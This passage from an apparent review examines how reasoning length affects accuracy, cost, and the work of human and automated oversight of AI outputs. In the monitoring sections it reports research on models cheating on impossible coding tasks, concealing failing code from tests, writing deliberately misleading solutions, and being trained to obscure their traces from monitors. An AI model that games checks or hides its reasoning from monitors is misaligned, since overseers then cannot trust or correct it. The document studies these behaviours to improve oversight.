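The clearest evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy comes from tasks designed to expose this effect. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details, and others asked for predictions from data with misleading patterns. Claude models became increasingly distracted by the irrelevant details. OpenAI's models resisted the distractions but relied too much on how the problem was framed. Because the researchers looked for tasks with this effect, the results show that such tasks exist but not that they are common.

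A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* suggests that, among runs with the same token budget, a model that becomes confused may both write more and answer wrongly. The confusion would then cause both the error and the extra length. Comparing answers to the same question doesn't rule this out, because a model can become confused in one run and not in the next.

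*Lost in the Noise* (2026) compared five answers to each question, sorted by length. Without distracting material, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. When the researchers added misleading material to the questions, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model. The added material also made answers longer and less accurate overall. Because the researchers controlled whether this material was present, the experiment shows directly that a single cause can increase both length and errors.

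Experiments that change the length of a model's reasoning give different results depending on how they change it. Althoubi cites one that forced models to continue past their natural stopping point, which lowered their accuracy and made their answers more varied. But when Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets on GPQA, accuracy rose, and the errors of all but one model became slightly more consistent. Wang and Reid rewrote reasoning traces to express the same steps in more words, which usually raised accuracy by one to four percentage points, although many of the individual gains could be due to chance.

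Rewarding a model for shorter answers can also improve accuracy. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B this way, its accuracy rose on questions it had been getting right between a quarter and half of the time. Training changes how a model reasons as well as how much it writes, so this is only indirect evidence about length. Rewarding longer answers made them longer, but later in training the added text became increasingly repetitive.

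Together, these experiments don't support a general rule that longer reasoning causes errors. Studies of harmful overthinking have found that continued reasoning can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but a model may also need a long trace to reach the right answer. A long run may well be more accurate than usual if the user requested it through the effort setting, but a long run that nobody requested may mean that the model got stuck.

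### Unsteady cost and unsteady answers

Whether a model with unsteady cost is less dependable depends partly on what "dependable" means. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, include steady cost in their definition. They run each task five times and divide the standard deviation of each resource, such as money or time, by its average. The score is

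resource consistency = exp(−average of these ratios).

If every resource typically varies by 10% of its average, the score is 0.90. At 50% it is 0.61. Another part of the definition measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p, it is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in half of its attempts scores 0. One that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails.

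In tests of 15 models on two sets of agent tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that token and computing use varied greatly between runs, and that for most models it became less predictable on harder tasks. Consistency in this use makes up a ninth of their overall reliability score. Including it is reasonable for customers who have to set a budget, but because the score already counts variable cost against a model, using the score as evidence that variable cost goes with wrong answers would be circular.

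Comparisons of how much costs vary also need to account for average cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that the spread in a coding agent's cost, in dollars, grew almost in proportion to its average cost. The cost of a task that averages $10 will therefore tend to vary by about ten times as many dollars as the cost of one that averages $1, even if both vary by the same percentage.

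The best test of the claim so far is *ReasonBENCH*, by Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (December 2025, later revised). They ran 12 models on six kinds of task, including arithmetic puzzles, programming and sonnets, and repeated every combination 30 times. They also tested ten ways of prompting or organising a single model. The variation figures below use a standardised scale, where higher numbers mean less steady results.

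| Model | Average score | Variation in score | Variation in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.62 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0.40 | 1.66 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.35 | 3.94 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 3.40 | 0.75 |

Models with steadier costs did not generally have steadier scores. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between variation in cost and variation in score is about −0.13, though 12 models are too few to rule out a modest link. GPT-5.4 mini had some of the steadiest scores but some of the least steady costs. Qwen3-235B had the least steady scores, yet its cost varied less than GPT-5.4 mini's.

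Balachandran and colleagues also found that token use on a single question often varied widely even when a model got it right all five times, particularly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A wide spread, such as GPT-5 Mini's 9.7-fold spread on one AIME problem, is a good reason to leave room in a budget, but it doesn't make the answer doubtful.

Potamitis and colleagues also varied the effort setting on three models, with ten runs at each level. Output tokens rose at every step, but the differences in score were no larger than the variation between identical runs, and the scores didn't become steadier. Ten runs can miss a small gain, and other tests have found clear gains from extra effort. Still, a customer can't assume that a higher setting will give better or more consistent answers on a particular task.

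Potamitis and colleagues call a run a joint failure if its quality is below the median and its cost is above the median. They report that low-cost methods don't have joint failures and that high-cost methods are at risk of them. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because a method that never costs more than the median can't meet the definition, however bad its answers are.

### What an unusually long run tells a user

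A long run is informative only when compared with the normal length for the same model, effort setting and kind of question. Suppose a user has records of 1,000 such answers, 900 right and 100 wrong. If 5% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones exceeded 15,000 tokens, there would be 65 long answers, 45 right and 20 wrong. A long answer would be wrong 31% of the time, compared with 10% for all answers.

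That justifies checking a long answer more closely, but not rejecting it. Rejecting every long answer would discard more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. A normal length is little reassurance either, because 80 of the 100 wrong answers would be of normal length.

The user could ask the same question again. In Althoubi's tests, agreement between repeated answers was a better guide to correctness than length. But agreement is also an imperfect guide, because reasoning makes a model's mistakes more alike. When Qwen3-8B gave two wrong answers to the same MATH500 problem, they matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. A long run followed by several matching answers is less worrying than a long run alone, although the matching answers could all be wrong.

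### Why the same reasoning fails between models

Comparing the token counts of two different models is little help in judging whether a particular answer is right, because each model has its own normal length. Bai and colleagues compared eight models on 230 software problems that all of them solved and 100 that none of them solved, and the models ranked about the same by token use on both sets. On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the gap remained even on the problems that every model solved.

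Longer output can go with higher accuracy, lower accuracy or little difference in accuracy. In Bai and colleagues' tests, models that used more tokens were generally more accurate, but Kimi-K2 cost the most and was the least accurate. In the Microsoft study, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three percentage points of each other on AIME 2025, although DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens. Ballon and colleagues found that the newer o3-mini, at medium effort, was more accurate than o1-mini on the olympiad problems, although the two models had almost the same distribution of reasoning lengths.

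Token use can be higher on failed tasks and still not show which versions of a product are less reliable. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of the software around a coding agent. Failed tasks used more resources than successful ones, but token use and success were almost uncorrelated across the releases (−0.02).

The invented models A and B both got 80 of 100 questions right, but an answer of 10,000 tokens is ordinary for Model B and ten times the normal length for Model A. That length might be a reason to check Model A's answer, but it is no reason to trust Model B less. To find out which model is more reliable, a user would have to run both several times on the same questions and compare how often each is right.

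## How process cost affects the work of oversight

A customer who receives a proof, a contract summary or a program usually has no answer key like a benchmark's, so someone has to decide whether to trust the output. The oversight burden is the time and skill that a person or a monitoring system needs to make that decision. It includes reading the working, judging the result, and following up doubts, for example by rerunning a program or asking the model to explain a step. Long traces clearly add to the reading, but it is much less clear whether they make judging the result and following up doubts harder or easier.

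### Reading time with and without a monitor

A 2,000-token trace contains about 1,500 words, and a 40,000-token trace contains about 30,000. At an assumed 250 words a minute, the first takes six minutes to read and the second takes two hours. Technical text would probably take longer.

The rest of the work need not grow with the length of the trace. Suppose that judging each result takes 10 minutes, and that one answer in five raises a doubt that takes 30 minutes to settle. Together these add an average of 16 minutes per answer to the reading time, for a total of 22 minutes with the short trace and 136 with the long one. The long trace therefore takes about six times as much work, although it has 20 times as many tokens.

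Many developers use a monitor, a program that reads traces and flags suspicious ones for a person. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are faulty, and the monitor flags 8 of them along with 9 of the 90 sound ones. A person then has 17 traces to read:

| Reading time for 100 answers | 2,000-token traces | 40,000-token traces |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads every trace | 10 hours | 200 hours |
| A person reads the 17 flagged traces | 1.7 hours | 34 hours |
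| A person reads a 750-word passage that the monitor marks in each of the 17 | 51 minutes | 51 minutes |

With marked passages, trace length no longer affects the person's reading time. The monitor has to process 4 million tokens instead of 200,000, but at $3 per million that costs $12. The more serious problem is that the monitor misses two faulty answers. If longer traces helped it catch them, the extra tokens could be well worth paying for.

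### The case for shorter working

A reviewer can check every step of a six-minute trace but is likely to skim a two-hour one. Raw traces are also unpleasant to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), different groups of people read DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or program-generated step-by-step solutions known to be correct. People rated the raw traces as the hardest to interpret and reported more mental demand, effort and frustration when reading them. These ratings measure how the work felt, so someone who finds a summary pleasant to read may still miss an error in it.

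Reviewers can also save time by reading selectively. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared plain text with interactive displays that let people go straight to the relevant steps. Participants averaged 64.7 seconds per question with plain text and 57.9 seconds with an interactive graph. They were also better at finding the step that contained the error when they used the graph. The time saved is small compared with the variation between responses (a standard deviation of about 41 seconds). The improvement came from the presentation, so a developer could try an interactive display without making the model write less.

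### What longer working can reveal

Shortening a trace can remove repetition or steps that a reviewer needs. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) distinguishes legibility, which is whether a person can follow the trace, from coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. A trace that consists only of "the answer is 5" is perfectly legible but has almost no coverage.

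The most direct evidence on length comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025), in which GPT-5 read other models' work and tried to detect properties that the researchers could establish independently. Some tests use impossible coding tasks, so a model that passes the checks must have cheated, and the monitor has to find evidence of the cheating. In other tests, the researchers add something to the question, such as a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether it influenced the answer.

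A third kind uses problems with only a few known routes to the answer. One asks how fast a muon, a short-lived particle, is moving if it travels 1,000 metres in a laboratory before it decays and its average lifetime is two millionths of a second. Dividing the distance by the lifetime gives a speed faster than light, so the solver needs relativity, which gives about 86% of the speed of light. Experts listed three valid routes that use different results from relativity. When a model answers correctly, the monitor should be able to find one of those routes in the trace.

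The monitor's score is

score = share of real cases it flags × share of other cases it clears.

The monitor in the invented example flags 80% of the faulty answers and clears 90% of the sound ones, so it would score 0.72. Flagging at random scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0.

Guan and colleagues found that monitorability scores tended to rise as models wrote longer traces at higher effort settings. A monitor that saw only the trace did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answer. They also found that a developer could often replace a large model at low effort with a smaller one at higher effort, lose little capability, and get a considerably higher score. This takes more computation overall, which they call a "monitorability tax". Some tokens that look inefficient on a benchmark may therefore let a monitor detect cheating.

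Factors other than length also affected the scores. Among the models tested without tools, o3-mini had the best trade-off between score and length, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest scores. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may interpret other OpenAI models' traces more easily. Longer reasoning also may not help when the misbehaviour takes no planning. The monitor did worse on tasks with broken tools, where a model only had to pretend it had finished.

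A per-token measure would have been misleading in one of these experiments. Guan and colleagues deliberately rewarded a model for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. The monitor's score fell, but the traces became so much shorter that the score per token rose at first.

The monitor can also help follow up doubts. Asking the model further questions, and showing the monitor the reasoning behind its replies, substantially improved detection in many of the tests. This suggests that the model could write more only when a doubt arises, which would take less compute than producing a long trace for every answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since released most of the test data and the scoring code, with a new filter for cases in which random variation obscures the effect, so other groups can now check the results.

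Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in open-weight models. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 models, cut the correct ones at many points, and had two small models continue from each cut. They counted a trace as more useful if the small models reached the right answer more often across the cuts. Longer traces were generally more useful, with a correlation of 0.68. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, ranked 11th for usefulness.

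Finishing someone else's solution is a different task from checking it, so the researchers also had small models judge whether traces were right or wrong. On mathematics problems that most of the 12 models had failed, the main monitor's F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, was 0.80 for Kimi K2 Thinking's traces and 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B's. When the researchers planted errors, usefulness predicted how many of the monitor's alarms were justified (a correlation of 0.90), even after they allowed for length (0.84), so the content of a trace mattered as well as its length. On science questions the link disappeared once they allowed for length, probably because the small models lacked the necessary facts.

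### When training rewards brevity

Developers can cut costs by penalising length during training, but this gives the model no incentive to keep a step that only a reviewer needs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on GPT-OSS-120B. A language model rated each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage and for legibility, and the overall score was the square root of the product of the two ratings. A fully legible trace with a coverage of 3 would score √(4 × 3), or 3.46.

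| Questions | Before the penalty | After 100 training steps | After 200 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The scores fell on all three sets and kept falling as training continued. The declines are modest, though, and a rating by a language model doesn't prove that a human reviewer would miss more errors.

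Much of the loss was also avoidable. Anwar and colleagues trained the shortened model again, this time rewarding a trace if it predicted the output that followed better than the model's other traces on the same question did. If an output has a probability of 0.9 given its own trace and 0.3 on average across all the traces, a reader can learn a good deal from that trace about what the model would do.

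On GPQA Diamond, the extra training recovered 56.3% of the lost score and kept 80.2% of the token savings. For example, if the penalty had cut traces from 5,000 tokens to 2,000, the extra training would have lengthened them to only about 2,600. The method worked less well on AIME, where it recovered 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the savings.

Another experiment separated the effect of a trace's length from that of its content. It started with a small model that had learned to pass visible programming tests while concealing that its code failed others. A monitor caught 1.4% of these failures. After the model was trained to write more informative traces, the monitor caught 37.4%. When the model was instead rewarded only for writing more, its traces were about as long as the informative ones, but the monitor caught 3.9%. Making traces longer therefore helped the monitor much less than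 including the relevant reasoning.

The conflict between performance and ease of checking predates today's reasoning models. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions hard for people to judge in limited time. To address this, they alternated between training two models over several rounds. A small "verifier" learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, while a larger "prover" sometimes had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier and sometimes wrong ones that fooled it.

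As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately but became worse at detecting the deliberately misleading ones. The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Their results suggest that developers can train directly for ease of checking, without relying on output length to achieve it.

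### How people use the working

Leaving out a step is a particularly risky way to shorten a trace, because people often fail to notice the gap. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one example of a model's reasoning about a moral situation and asked whether it contained an error. Participants flagged 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations. Gaps may be harder to see in moral reasoning because moral questions have no agreed method of solution, but Sun and colleagues found that people were also close to chance on mathematics solutions with a missing step. A reviewer may therefore get through a short trace quickly because they missed an error.

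A complete trace is not always a great help either. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation:

| What people saw | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
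|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures only partly support this, because people who saw the full trace accepted more right answers than those who saw only the answer, but the two groups accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate. The groups are also small, and the gap between 60.4% and 53.8% amounts to about 13 judgements out of roughly 200, which could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that none of the explanations made these non-specialists good at catching errors.

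The format of a reasoning trace can affect how well people check it, even when the number of steps is about the same. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six formats on 50 people, using traces that averaged about four steps. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct traces. With a format that states a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of correct traces. Yet more participants chose the plan format as their favourite, so reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to how well they can check.

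### Why a token count is a poor measure of the burden

How much work a text creates for a reviewer depends on what the reviewer has to do with it. A reviewer can check the factors of 8,633 with one multiplication, even if the trace that produced them is 40,000 tokens long. A routine installation log of the same length may take minutes to review, because the reviewer can search it for error messages. A ten-line proof may take a specialist hours to check if each line relies on a result they have to reconstruct. Checking the proof also requires skills that few people have, which neither a token count nor a reading time reflects.

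Many customers see at most a summary of the reasoning trace, so how much they can read is unrelated to how long the trace is. A customer could read a 300-word summary of a 40,000-token trace in little more than a minute, but would not know what it left out. The provider can run a monitor on the full trace. Customers therefore pay for the long reasoning, but the provider gets most of its value for oversight. Even a full trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so reading all of it doesn't guarantee a sound judgement.

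### When output grows faster than review

The number of answers also adds to the burden, whatever their length. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review, from 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The company's total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

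| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did more review work even though they reviewed a smaller percentage of changes, because the total number of changes grew so much. If the percentages cover the same periods as the volume figures, there were 310 changes after for every 100 before. People reviewed 89 of the first 100 and about 211 of the 310, more than twice as many. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The changes also got longer, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61.

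Reviewers seem to have coped by looking less closely. The median reviewer continued to comment on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reversals are a crude measure, though, because they miss defects nobody has found yet. The company was also unusually well placed to adopt AI, so its experience may not be typical.

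Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI authorship, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the study weighted its figures by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific contributors rather than a general habit of leaving AI-written code unreviewed.

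*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds was about the same for both, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval and merging. Neither figure measures how long reviewers worked, because a round may last a minute or an hour, and a change that takes a day to merge may have spent most of that day in a queue.

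### Measuring minutes and missed errors

An evaluator could measure the effect on oversight directly by recording how many minutes reviewers spend and how many errors they catch. Dividing the total time, including time spent on rejected answers, by the number of accepted answers gives the reviewer time per accepted answer. The share of wrong answers that reviewers reject is the error-detection rate. An evaluator needs both figures, because a reviewer who accepts every answer without reading it spends little time but catches no errors.

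Models A and B, the invented pair that each get 80 of 100 questions right, could produce results like these:

| | Model A, 1,000-token traces | Model B, 10,000-token traces |
|---|---|---|
| Total reviewer time | 500 minutes | 1,200 minutes |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right answers rejected | 4 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Answers accepted | 86 | 80 |
| Reviewer minutes per accepted answer | 5.8 | 15.0 |
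| Accepted answers that are wrong | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Model B's answers take more than twice as long to review, but reviewers accept fewer than half as many wrong ones. Catching the six additional errors takes 700 more minutes, or nearly two hours per error. That much extra time would be reasonable for medical calculations but not for restaurant suggestions. If Model B's extra tokens were mostly repetition, reviewers could also end up accepting more wrong answers from it, not fewer.

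To test whether trace length itself affects oversight, an evaluator would attach short and long traces to the same answers and assign them to reviewers at random. Some reviewers should see only a summary or the answer alone, since that is what many customers get, and others should work with a monitor. The measured time should include the time reviewers spend following up doubts. Lim and colleagues recorded both time and error location, but they compared formats, and four-step traces are a poor guide to how people handle 40,000 tokens.

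The test should include mistakes that models made naturally. In Roytburg and colleagues' experiments, the monitor scored 0.83 on GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics traces when the errors were planted and 0.47 when they were the model's own. The natural errors came from harder problems, which may explain part of the drop, but harder problems are also where people most need a reviewer's help.

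## When correctness is enough, and how to report cost when it is not

When a computer can check an answer completely, people need very little time to review it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down and had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof as a written paper and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and then spent 17 hours on formal verification.

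If every agent ran the whole time, the search took 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for one agent. At an assumed $5 per agent-hour, it would have cost $4.4 million, more than four times the $1 million prize named in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The proof would be just as correct and useful to mathematicians if the search had cost ten times as much.

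### The case for accuracy alone

Cost matters least when an answer is very valuable and a computer can check it reliably, and the Navier–Stokes result meets both conditions. Thousands of agents could have gone wrong without doing harm as long as one line of work succeeded, because the checker rejects failed attempts. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the intended one, but reading the statement of a theorem takes far less time than reading the work of 10,000 agents. For example, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, describes OpenAI's proof as covering the "forced" equations, in which something outside the fluid pushes it, so a reader interested in unforced flow would need to notice the difference.

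Prices also change, usually downwards, so a cost table goes out of date faster than an accuracy table. If a provider halves a model's price, every dollar figure for that model becomes outdated. Publishing token counts mostly solves this, since readers can multiply them by the current price.

Accuracy rankings don't last long either. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a set of unfamiliar games with no stated rules or goals. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By December, according to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% on ARC Prize's standard set-up.

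The case for judging models on accuracy alone is therefore strong for a famous theorem, but much weaker for the everyday questions that make up most customers' bills. An answer to one of those may be worth a few cents, and nobody can fully check it.

### What an error has to cost

Suppose Model C is right 90% of the time at $0.10 per question, and Model D is right 92% of the time at $1.00. If a wrong answer costs the user E dollars, the average total cost per question is

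Model C: $0.10 + 0.10 × E

Model D: $1.00 + 0.08 × E.

The totals are equal when 0.02 × E = $0.90, which gives E = $45. Model D is the better choice only if an error costs more than $45.

| Cost of one error | Total per question, Model C | Total per question, Model D |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.60 | $1.40 |
| $45 | $4.60 | $4.60 |
| $500 | $50.10 | $41.00 |

A shop that loses $5 when a model mislabels a product photo should choose Model C, while an importer that pays a $500 penalty for each wrong customs form should choose Model D. Ranking the models by correct answers per dollar would put Model C nearly ten times ahead in both cases.

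No fixed penalty weight can suit both users. In a score that subtracts a cost penalty from accuracy, the right penalty is 100 ÷ E percentage points per dollar, which is 20 points for the shop and 0.2 for the importer. OckScore applies the same token penalty for every user, so it can suit only some of them.

The $45 threshold also depends on what the price includes. If Model D's answers take five minutes longer to review and a reviewer earns $30 an hour, each answer costs another $2.50. That raises the difference in cost to $3.40 and the threshold to $170.

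A small gap in accuracy makes the threshold very uncertain. If two models like these make independent errors, chance typically shifts the measured gap between them by about three points on a 200-question test. The threshold would be $90 if the true gap were one point and $22.50 if it were four. If Model D is not actually more accurate, it is the worse choice no matter how much an error costs.

When a check is cheap and complete, the user can repeat the question until an answer passes. If the check is free and each attempt is independent, a right answer costs an average of $0.11 from Model C and $1.09 from Model D, so Model C is the better choice even for the importer. Reliable checking therefore favours cheap models on any question they can sometimes answer. With such a check, an expensive search is justified only when cheaper models fail every time, as they probably did on Navier–Stokes.

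### Fixed budgets and matched accuracy

Errors matter more to some users than to others, so a good report gives users enough information to make their own choice. One way to report cost is to give accuracy at a fixed budget, as ARC Prize does in its annual competition. Entrants' programs run without internet access and with limited hardware and time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition, reports a top score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task. Faisal reports a winning score of 91.25% in 2026.

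Results obtained under the same fixed budget are easy to compare, but they apply only to that budget. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard using four GPUs for up to twelve hours. To fit a model with 176 billion parameters on that hardware, Frieder removed parts of it and stored others at very low precision. Such a score partly measures skill at working within the limits, and a larger budget might well change the ranking.

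A pass mark can also include a budget. For its 2025 grand prize, ARC Prize required at least 85% accuracy at about $2.50 per task. Under such a rule, an entry that scores 84% at $0.10 per task wins nothing, although many users would prefer it to one that just qualifies.

Cost at matched accuracy is the cost for each system to reach the same score, but a true match is hard to get. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 per task. They describe it as level with the top three competition scores of 2025 and over 5,000 times cheaper. But the winner of that competition scored 24%, and AlexNot was scored on the public questions while the competition entries were scored on private ones. The accuracies therefore match only loosely, though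 the cost gap is so large that AlexNot is clearly much cheaper.

### Curves and frontiers

Evaluators can plot a curve of a model's results across effort settings instead of choosing one budget or one target. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and connects the points for each model's settings with a line. ARC Prize notes that these lines typically flatten as a model reasons longer.

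GPT-6 Astra's results don't follow that pattern. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores and total costs for two harnesses, which are programs that show the model each game state and carry out its moves. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

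| Effort setting | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the adapter, every increase in effort lowered the cost, probably because a model that thinks more before each move wastes fewer moves, and each move means sending and processing more text. A customer who chose a low effort setting to save money would have paid more for a slightly worse result.

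The frontier, which is the set of options that no other option dominates, shortens the list of choices further. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and cost and better on one of them. Only two of Astra's 12 runs are on the frontier, both with the adapter. The max run scored 98.6% for $17,332, and the high run scored 99.9% for $18,817. Anyone who wants higher scores and lower costs can ignore the other ten, however much an error costs them.

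A user still has to choose among the options on a frontier. Models C and D would both be on it, and choosing between them would require the $45 calculation. An option can also be left off the frontier because of a difference due to chance. The adapter's xhigh run is off the frontier because it scored 0.2 points less than the max run and cost $815 more. ARC Prize ran each setting once, so a second run could reverse the order of the two scores.

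### ARC Prize's rules for reporting cost

ARC Prize publishes a testing policy that covers most of what a reader needs to interpret these figures. It calculates cost from providers' public prices, so the result is close to what a customer would pay but includes the provider's profit. It often tests several effort settings and says it will explain when it leaves one out. For example, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) states that a short testing window allowed only the high setting on ARC-AGI-3. Models run without tools such as code execution unless ARC Prize states otherwise, and unfinished tasks count as wrong.

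The policy has two weaknesses. ARC Prize uses a single run instead of an average. Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, half its score with no reasoning effort, and a reader can't tell from one run whether the setting or bad luck caused the drop. The policy also caps each run at $10,000, and the notes limit the leaderboard to systems that cost less than that. All 12 Astra runs cost more, so the published rule doesn't match what ARC Prize did.

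The choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. Faisal gives these ARC-AGI-3 results from December 2026:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads when all the models use the same harness. François Chollet, who devised ARC-AGI, told The Decoder that letting providers use different settings is acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". That rule is sensible, provided nobody ranks adapter scores against standard ones.

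### Counting actions instead of tokens

ARC-AGI-3 also builds one kind of efficiency into the score itself. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a typical person takes on first playing the same level:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions, a model that takes 10 scores 1, one that takes 20 scores 0.25, and one that takes 100 scores 0.01. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. Suppose a model matches people on two levels of a three-level game and takes twice as many actions on the other. If the slow level is the first, the game score is (0.25 + 2 + 3) ÷ 6, or 87.5%. If it is the last, the score is (1 + 2 + 0.75) ÷ 6, or 62.5%.

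A level score can't exceed 1.15, which a model reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline. Using even fewer actions doesn't raise the score. ARC Prize found that Astra, with the adapter at max effort, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average, so its score reflects only a small part of its advantage.

The score's meaning depends on which player sets the baseline. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported. It is now the median player, or the slower of the middle two when the number of players is even. If the second-best player took 8 actions and the median player 12, a model that took 12 would score 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. Even under the new rule, 100% is well above ordinary human play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on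 the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Counting actions measures how much experience a model needs to learn a game, which matters when each action is slow or risky, but it leaves out reasoning and tool calls. Astra used actions more efficiently than people did, but was almost certainly far less efficient in money. Its cheapest run cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed, so the same money would have covered more than 1,350 attempts before bonuses.

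ARC Prize also puts the cost of the electricity a player's brain uses at less than a tenth of a cent per game. Comparing that with Astra's bill is misleading because the bill covers hardware and profit as well as electricity.

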